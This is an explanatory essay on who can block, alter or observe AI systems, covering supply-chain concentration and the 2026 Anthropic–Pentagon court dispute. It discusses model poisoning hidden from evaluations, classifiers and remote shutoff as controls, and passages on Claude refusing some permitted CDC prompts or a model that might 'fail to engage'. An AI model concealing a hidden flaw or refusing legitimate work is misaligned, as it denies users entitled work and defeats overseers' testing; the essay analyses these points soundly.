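# Who can block, change or switch off an AI system: access, tuning, compute and updates as checks on power and as points of capture

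## Where an AI system can be blocked, changed or switched off

Several organisations usually have some say over whether an AI system in everyday use runs and how it behaves. One company trains the model, another often owns the machines it runs on, a third designed the chips, and the customer adds its own instructions. These controls can protect people. For example, a supplier can shut out a fraudster, and a customer can refuse an update it has not tested. They can also be used to apply pressure, because a supplier that can shut out a fraudster can also shut out a hospital. Since 2023, companies, governments and armed forces have disagreed over who may use these controls and for what purposes.

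Whoever has a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, can run and alter the model. With a *hosted model*, the weights stay on the machines of the supplier or a cloud company, and customers reach the model over a network. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights and run them.

### One request from a hospital

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant built on a hosted model to summarise a patient's notes before discharge. Half a dozen parties could block the summary or change its content.

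The request depends on two accounts. The hospital's IT department grants the doctor a login and can withdraw it, which stops only that doctor. The hospital has its own account with the supplier, and if the supplier suspends it, every ward loses access. The supplier typically does this when the hospital breaches the *usage policy*, the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with the model.

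The assistant then combines the notes with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation ("write for a family doctor, do not suggest doses"). The operator is the hospital or the software firm that sold it the assistant. Doctors usually cannot see the prompt, and anyone who edits it changes every later summary without retraining the model.

Before the text reaches the model, it may have to pass a *safety classifier*, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. The supplier normally decides how strict the classifier is. Emergency departments routinely write notes on poisonings and overdoses, and a crude classifier could easily mistake these for harmful requests.

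The model computes the summary from its weights, which the supplier holds and the hospital never receives. Someone may have *fine-tuned* the model, that is, trained it further to change its behaviour, perhaps on a few thousand old discharge letters. Even when the hospital picks the letters, the supplier often runs the training on its own machines and keeps the fine-tuned model there.

Those machines are in a data centre that may belong to a cloud company, which could turn them off even if it has no contract with the hospital. The chips that do the arithmetic are *accelerators*, processors built for training and running large models. The chips' designer has no part in the doctor's request and matters mainly when chips fail or the cloud company wants more of them. But it also supplies the *firmware*, the low-level software a chip needs to start and run. Governments can use export licences to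 decide which countries the chips may go to.

The classifier may also check the answer on its way back, and the supplier may keep a copy of the exchange if the contract allows it. The supplier also holds the *update right*, the legal and technical power to replace or alter software that a customer already uses. This affects future requests, because the supplier decides when the next version takes over. A hospital that has checked five hundred summaries from the old version knows little for certain about the new one. As a technical example, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the endpoints of its model GPT-3.5 (the addresses through which other programs reach it).

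Real chains are often longer than the hospital's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists ties between organisations that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Either Microsoft or OpenAI could presumably end that access, though the licence is only with Microsoft. The map omits private deals and is densest around the 36 model providers from which the search began, but its entries seem accurate. Of 50 drawn at random, 45 matched their source in every field the researchers checked, four had sources they could not check, and one had the wrong status.

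### Vetoes, chokepoints and capture

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in legislatures. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses that term for the individuals or groups who must agree before a law can change. A constitution creates some of them, such as the American president, House and Senate, and party politics creates others, such as the members of a governing coalition. The set of new laws that all of them would prefer to the existing one shrinks as the players become more numerous, further apart in their aims and more united internally. When that set is small, large changes become impossible. One player, the agenda setter, makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and can pick the outcome it likes best among those they would accept.

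A *veto point* in an AI system is a position whose holder must agree before an action can go ahead. A hospital holds a veto point if it has to approve each new version of a model, and the supplier, which proposes the versions, is the agenda setter. If new versions install automatically, the hospital can only accept them or stop using the model.

The analogy with a legislature breaks down in one important respect. A legislative veto preserves the status quo because the old law stays in force without anyone's help, but a hosted model keeps running only while several parties continue to supply it. Adding parties who can veto changes therefore makes a system more stable, while adding parties who can withdraw makes it more likely to stop running. If eight parties each had a 1% chance of withdrawing in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance that at least one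 would withdraw is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Tsebelis declines to say whether stability is good, because that depends on what one thinks of the status quo. The same is true of AI systems, since everyone wants a fast change when a model has begun to get drug doses wrong.

An actor may also hold a veto without using it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) says that all veto player analysis assumes an actor with a veto will use it against whatever goes against her interests. A supplier usually has an interest in keeping a paying customer, so predicting when it will cut one off requires some account of what else it wants or fears.

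A *chokepoint* is a position that a service must pass through and that has few substitutes, so its holder can cut others off. The idea comes mostly from Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* begins with the 2018 American sanctions on Iran. Many of the penalties fell on foreign firms, some perhaps with no presence in the United States, and European governments protested without success. Farrell and Newman explain this by the shape of economic networks. Newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections, users benefit when others use the same network, and well-connected members learn more than the rest. As a result, a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and a state with authority over a hub can use it in ways its builders never intended.

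The main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from First National City Bank of New York. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to widen access, which led more institutions to rely on it. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, a larger dependence than the one the banks had tried to avoid.

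Farrell and Newman write that a state can use a hub to read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that permit the action. In bank messaging, the United States, acting with its allies, could do both. On the internet, it could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off.

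The article is about states, and firms appear in it mainly as hub owners whom states pressure. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term more broadly, as a condition in which an "actor" exploits its place in a network for a bargaining advantage. A company can be such an actor. The distinction matters in practice for AI, because a customer who has lost access needs to know whether the supplier made the decision itself or obeyed an order.

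*Capture* occurs when the holder of a control, or someone who gains hold of it, uses it for purposes outside the rules under which it was given. An employee of the software firm who edits the hospital's system prompt so that summaries favour one company's drug commits capture, as does a thief who uses a stolen administrator's password. A supplier that suspends the hospital for breaking a published rule does not, however harsh the rule. Under this definition, a supplier whose contract lets it suspend anyone for any reason can hardly commit capture, because it has no rules to break. It therefore also matters who wrote the rule and who can review its use.

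### To block, to alter and to observe

Control over an AI system takes at least three forms. Blocking stops a request, a user or the whole service. Altering changes what the system does while it keeps running. Observing means seeing requests and answers. Farrell and Newman's two effects cover observing and blocking but not altering, perhaps because a bank message is worthless unless it arrives as the sender wrote it. A model generates a new answer each time, so whoever controls its weights or prompt can affect the content of every answer.

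The difference between blocking, altering and observing an exchange with an AI system matters most to the user. A doctor whose request fails knows at once and can phone someone, but she would have no reason to suspect a subtly altered summary. Observation may leave no trace on the ward.

Who holds each power depends largely on where the weights are. The table shows the usual division of powers in three arrangements, though contracts and technical details can change any entry.

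| Arrangement | Who can block | Who can alter | Who can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | The supplier, at once, through the account or the classifier; the cloud company, by stopping the machines; the customer, for its own staff | The supplier, through weights, classifier and new versions; the customer, through the system prompt and any fine-tuning on offer | The supplier, within the limits of the contract; the customer, for its own use |
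| Installed in the customer's own secure cloud | The customer day to day; the cloud company; the supplier only by refusing renewals and new versions, unless the software needs its permission to start | The supplier makes new versions and the customer decides when to install them; the customer sets the prompt | The customer; the supplier sees what the customer passes on; the cloud company's view depends on the encryption |
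| Downloaded open weights on the customer's own machines | The customer; the developer cannot recall a copy | The customer, who can retrain the model or remove its safeguards | The customer |

In the middle arrangement, the supplier can lose both its view of the system and its quick means of stopping it, yet remain the only party able to improve it. It can then exert leverage only by withholding the next version. With open weights, the supplier no longer controls the copy, but the customer still needs chips and electricity and becomes responsible for keeping the system safe. Open weights may or may not be a realistic fallback for a customer who has lost a hosted model. They also help a hospital administrator who wants to misuse the system, because the supplier can no longer block the misuse.

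### How concentrated each layer is

A chokepoint can exist only where substitutes are scarce, which economists usually measure first with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly gives 10,000, and ten equal firms give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is about 2.6 for the three firms above. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

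Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the layers of the AI supply chain, using figures compiled as of July 2026. The last column below is calculated by simple division.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the accelerator | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
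| Accelerators | about 86% | none given; the share implies 7,396 to 7,592 | 1.3 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working accelerator | about 90% (TSMC of Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML of the Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1 |

For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86%. Its square is 7,396, and the other 14% can add at most 196, so the sum of squared shares is between 7,396 and 7,592.

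Markets become more concentrated closer to the physical inputs, where merger law has little effect because the firms are in other countries. Cen and colleagues find a similar ordering when they rank organisations by how much they supply others rather than depend on them. TSMC ranks at the top and American government bodies near the bottom.

The figures vary in quality. Those for chips are market estimates for 2025, some from analysts rather than audited counts. The figure for model use comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its users can already switch models easily, so they are a poor guide to a hospital that has spent a year fitting one model into its records system. In January 2026, Brookings cited research finding that closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) took about 80% of usage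 and 96% of revenue, but Akimitsu estimated that Chinese open-weight models alone drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July. The market may have changed that fast, but more likely the answer also depends heavily on whose requests one counts.

### Why market share is not enough

When a customer loses a supplier, the service stops for as long as it takes to find another, test it and move over, less the time that existing stocks can cover. If the change takes *T* weeks and stocks last *S* weeks, the gap is *T* − *S* weeks, or zero if stocks outlast the change. Market share affects *T*, since a market with only one firm offers no alternative supplier. But it is only one of several influences on *T*, so even a perfect index of market share would not measure a chokepoint.

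The measures can diverge widely, as two invented cases show. A clinic has two equal suppliers to choose from, an index of 5,000, and has already tested both. If one drops it, the clinic is back at work within a day. A hospital has ten equal suppliers to choose from, an index of 1,000, but needs six months to test any replacement on its own records, renegotiate the privacy terms and train its staff. The hospital is far more exposed than the clinic despite its lower index. This *qualification period*, the time needed to show that a substitute is good enough, also exists in hardware. A chip designer that changes memory supplier has to test the new part in its own product before shipping it.

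A chip already in a rack normally keeps working after its maker stops selling, so a refusal to sell chips takes effect slowly, by limiting repairs and expansion. Nobody can stockpile answers from a hosted model, so a suspended account does harm the same afternoon, even though the index rates this layer the least concentrated. Using the table of indices to rank the dangers to the hospital would therefore put them in nearly the reverse order, at least for the first few months. Over several years, the physical layers probably do matter more.

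Akimitsu accepts part of this objection, noting that a high share need not bring power over price where entry is easy or the buyer is strong, and adds that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise has little effect, but having none can halt production. China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, put its exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Other sources exist in principle. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and existing streams of bauxite and zinc could yield about five times current production if plants had the equipment to recover it. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up production when cheaper Chinese metal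 arrived, and a new entrant risks the same. Buyers can therefore have an alternative to a supplier with a 99% share, but it would take years to develop, and until then their position depends on their stocks.

Any dispute over one of these controls raises several practical questions. Who can use the control without asking anyone else? What rule governs its use, and did the holder write that rule? How much notice does the holder give? A few months' warning would let the hospital test a replacement while the old model still ran. Who reviews the decision, and can the reviewer reverse it in time to help? How quickly can the people affected find, buy and test a substitute?

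## Anthropic and the Pentagon: may a supplier limit what an army does with a model?

In 2026 two American courts ruled in a dispute between the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on the military's use of Claude, but the military would accept only limits set by law. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A judge in California struck down one declaration in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

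### From a negotiation to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to dedicated models, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Much of the detail about the dispute that followed comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin could decide the case without a trial because the government did not respond to most of Anthropic's evidence.

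She describes a good working relationship until the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and fires without a human decision.

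That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon demanded a new clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, an objection that better models might one day remove. On surveillance, he worried that AI made things possible that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much, and better models would add to that worry.

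On 9 January, Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left little room for compromise. A second dispute arose over a military operation overseas. An Anthropic executive had made a remark to a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation, and officials took this as a sign that the company might object. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Lin found no evidence showing what had troubled the executive or suggesting that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

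Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and gave an account of the meeting that the government does not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

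Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both if the army depends on it but cannot be sure of it. That answer works if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would refuse to help when the army needed it. But if he feared sabotage, it would have been odd to force the company to keep making models for the army.

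Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the directive would have barred a caterer at an air base from buying a Claude subscription for its accounts.

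The formal papers came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

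### A contract term, a trained refusal and remote access

The dispute was hard to follow because people on both sides spoke of Anthropic's "restrictions" as if they were all alike, when different kinds of restriction give a supplier very different amounts of power. A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep some access to the model after delivery and use it to block requests or shut the model down remotely.

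The two limits on Claude Gov were, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit", so an officer who broke Anthropic's military usage policy would still have got an answer from the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the department was using the model.

A model trained to refuse a type of request will refuse it even if the contract permits it. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for instance. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nobody at the agency seems to have thought the refusals were malicious.

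Once the Pentagon or one of its main contractors has installed Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot access it remotely, change it, switch it off or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene while a user is chatting with the model.

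| Kind of limit | What happens when an officer asks for a forbidden use | What Anthropic held on Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Claude answers, and the department is in breach if anyone finds out | The two limits, with no way to detect a breach |
| Trained refusal | Claude declines | Whatever training it gave the model before delivery, which the department could test |
| Remote access | The supplier blocks the request or stops the model | Nothing |

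These findings rest on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. Both had an interest in the outcome. But the government, which knows its own systems, had months to contradict the statements and offered no evidence against them.

New versions of Claude reach the military slowly. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, not by patching it like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model's security and evaluate its behaviour, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its responses with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to use the new model.

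In the terms Tsebelis uses for legislatures, Anthropic was the agenda setter for the Claude Gov software and the Pentagon was the only party with a veto over it. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next version of the software, but Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

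The Pentagon could have ignored the contract's wording but fought hard over it, probably because it gets Claude through contractors, whose lawyers take a breach seriously even when no outsider could notice it. A limit that exists only on paper can therefore restrain an army somewhat, as long as the army and its suppliers usually keep their contracts.

### How the government's reasons changed

In his memorandum Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the risk rose in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations and conducted the argument through the press, and as one of its leaders questioned a use of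 Claude while American forces were in action.

The government soon dropped its warning that Anthropic might interfere during operations. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration of 17 March, calling it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. His second declaration, a week later, omitted this claim and dealt only with new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", a harmful change that Anthropic might hide in a future version.

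Tests that imitate everyday tasks could well miss a hidden flaw, and a later section on secret loyalties explains how. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so the danger does not explain why Hegseth singled out Anthropic. It also fits badly with his offer to drop his threat if Anthropic signed the clause, because signing would not make the model any harder to poison.

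Michael's complaint about an "approval role" is stronger. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to phone the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander who has to phone a company during an attack is asking for permission, even if the software would obey him without the call. The arrangement Michael describes would have given a private firm a veto when delay is most dangerous. Anthropic meant the exception as a concession, and the two sides could perhaps have solved the problem by listing the permitted exceptions in advance.

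### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth sent Anthropic two designation letters signed on the same day. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, one relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged that letter before Lin along with the two directives of 27 February. The other relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. Congress requires challenges under that section to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

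Lin granted Anthropic interim relief on 26 March, suspending the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, without deciding who was right. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported. Each court's final ruling matched its interim one.

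| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious additions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded a firm that refused an essential contract term |
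| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion were enough |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking, which is close to the opposite of a company saying openly which uses it will not permit. She also listed the steps that Hegseth had skipped. The law obliges him to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, but his letters to the committees left this out. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion on social media. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors break off all commerce with Anthropic.

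Lin's finding of retaliation drew heavily on the government's own words. Michael had given Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have acted in the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking to the press. Lin did not believe this, because the same limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a threat, and talk of a designation began only after the dispute became public. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude at any time.

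In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the exclusion. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

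The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant wrongdoing. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating the model's function, whatever the company's reasons. RedState quotes Judge Katsas as saying he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

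The two judgments can be reconciled, since "any person" who may "manipulate" is a much wider category than "an adversary" who may "subvert". But the wording does not fully explain why they differ, because the two courts also described the facts differently.

The judges disagreed first about motive, with Lin seeing punishment for criticism and Katsas seeing a buyer turning away a seller who would not accept its terms. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the president's post and Hegseth's boycott, with their talk of "arrogance" and "Leftwing nut jobs", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same quarrel, so he probably had the same motive for both.

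The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the model. Lin found that the company could not enforce its two limits by technical means. Katsas, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, described it as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Each seems to be right about a different model, because Anthropic could do nothing to a Claude Gov that was already installed but could train the next one to refuse surveillance work. The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal an open refusal, though, before anyone came to rely on the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about models already in service, and that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training and on updates it could in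 theory supply.

The remaining risk is a refusal that testing does not catch. Katsas wrote of a "critical defense system" that might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, he had called the model unpredictable and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to keep a language model away from a missile battery, and it is close to the reason Anthropic gave for its limit on autonomous weapons.

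Under the majority's reading, any company that trains a model to refuse anything manipulates its function, so the definition may well cover every commercial model now on sale. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens the definition and leaves contractors unsure of their position. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, had backed Anthropic in court. The statute does limit exclusions in other ways, by requiring the Secretary to find that they are necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted both findings here, although one milder measure, letting the contract lapse and choosing another vendor, was fairly easy to think of. The government answered that this would not have kept Claude out of its subcontractors' work.

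### The dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, thought her colleagues had interpreted the 2018 act too broadly. Under their decision, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted by MeriTalk). In her view, Congress had passed the law to address dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not American companies that openly build safety restrictions into their products.

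The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition, but it appears to have dropped a "not". Her own words contradict that account, as do her remarks at the hearing in May. According to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, she said there that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

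On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists the four complaints in the petition. Anthropic says that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the notice and chance to reply that the statute requires, that the ruling contradicts the court's own precedents on fair procedure, and that it overlooks plain evidence of retaliation.

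The second complaint concerns whether the procedural lapses were harmless, a question on which the two courts reasoned in opposite ways. According to the petition, the majority held that they were, because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin refused to assume this about the lapses in her case, because the memorandum rested on a mistaken belief about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a single meeting. If courts excuse a missing hearing because the official was determined to go ahead anyway, the officials who most need to hear the other side can most easily skip the hearing.

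Outside lawyers have also commented on the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had specified which threats it meant. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to let the ruling stand, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are not many and full-court rehearings are rare.

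Until the court acts, the section 4713 designation binds contractors, and Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic against the broader measures. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed only one legal victory. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic can sell to them for their other business, and it can sell to civilian agencies.

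### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement apparently included a "safety layer" of some kind, though Lin wrote only that the two had "allegedly" agreed to it. Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. The Information published the memo a few days later. His description is weak evidence, because he was writing about a competitor on the day the Pentagon shut his own company out.

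Because Hegseth's January memorandum covers every contract for AI services, OpenAI and the other suppliers presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. Hegseth told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google have raised them, in a brief they filed in their personal capacities on Anthropic's side at the D.C. Circuit.

An "any lawful use" clause does not settle who controls the safeguards. A supplier that signs one gives up the right to object to a lawful use, but if it runs the model on its own machines behind its own classifier, it can still block any request at once and see what the army is asking. That would be more power than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. If the Pentagon runs the classifier, or can order the supplier to relax it, the classifier does not restrain the Pentagon's leaders, though it may still stop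 a careless or dishonest clerk. If the safeguards are refusals trained into the model, they stay the same until the Pentagon approves the next model. TheAI contract terms to check are therefore those that set out who may change or switch off the filter and whether the other party has to agree.

A supplier that keeps such a filter could also face the same penalty as Anthropic. A classifier that blocks lawful requests disrupts a product's function at least as plainly as training does, and under the majority's reading the supplier's good intentions would not protect it. The supplier would depend on the Secretary's goodwill, which a later Secretary might not extend.

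### Who should decide

The case for the government starts from the principle that elected officials and their appointees direct the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's management. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts Lin's point that invoking "national security" cannot end a court's review. But he faults her for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had already filed a brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit.

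Much of this is persuasive, whatever one thinks of surveillance. If Anthropic may attach conditions to the use of its model, so may other suppliers. One might forbid the use of its model in defence of an ally it disliked, or in an operation that would harm its sales abroad. Few people would want military policy to depend on which firm had the best model that year.

The principle does not justify everything Hegseth did. It entitles the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which nobody in either case denied, but it does not obviously entitle the Pentagon to hurt the company's other business. Congress is elected too, and Lin found that Hegseth had not met the conditions it set for these designations. Much also depends on who decides what is "lawful". In practice the executive's own lawyers decide first, often in secret, and a court may look at the question years later or never. Amodei claimed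 that AI greatly widens the gaps in surveillance law. If he is right, a promise to obey the law leaves those gaps open.

Anthropic argues that companies will stop refusing the government if it can ruin those that do. Governments have always needed other people's cooperation, and some of those people have refused. When a state replaces clerks and analysts with software, it has fewer people who can refuse, though the software's makers, and perhaps the models themselves, still could. The government also has other ways to pressure these companies, such as the June 2026 export order that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5.

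A supplier's refusal blocks a project only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose four companies make models good enough for some abusive project, and each has an even chance of refusing, independently of the others (these figures are invented). The probability that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If punishing one company for refusing lowers each firm's chance of refusing to one in five, the probability drops to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In this example, punishment removes nearly all the protection that refusals give, though that protection was already small. In Akimitsu's figures, the market for the use of models is the least concentrated layer of the supply chain, which also suggests that refusals give little protection.

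A refusal may do more good as a public warning. When a supplier says publicly that it has turned down a request, members of Congress, journalists and judges learn that someone made the request. One company is enough for this, even if three others quietly agree. This makes Lin's ruling on speech more important to Anthropic's argument than her reading of the procurement statute. A firm that loses a contract for refusing can still speak publicly about the request, but it probably will not if it expects to lose most of its customers for doing so.

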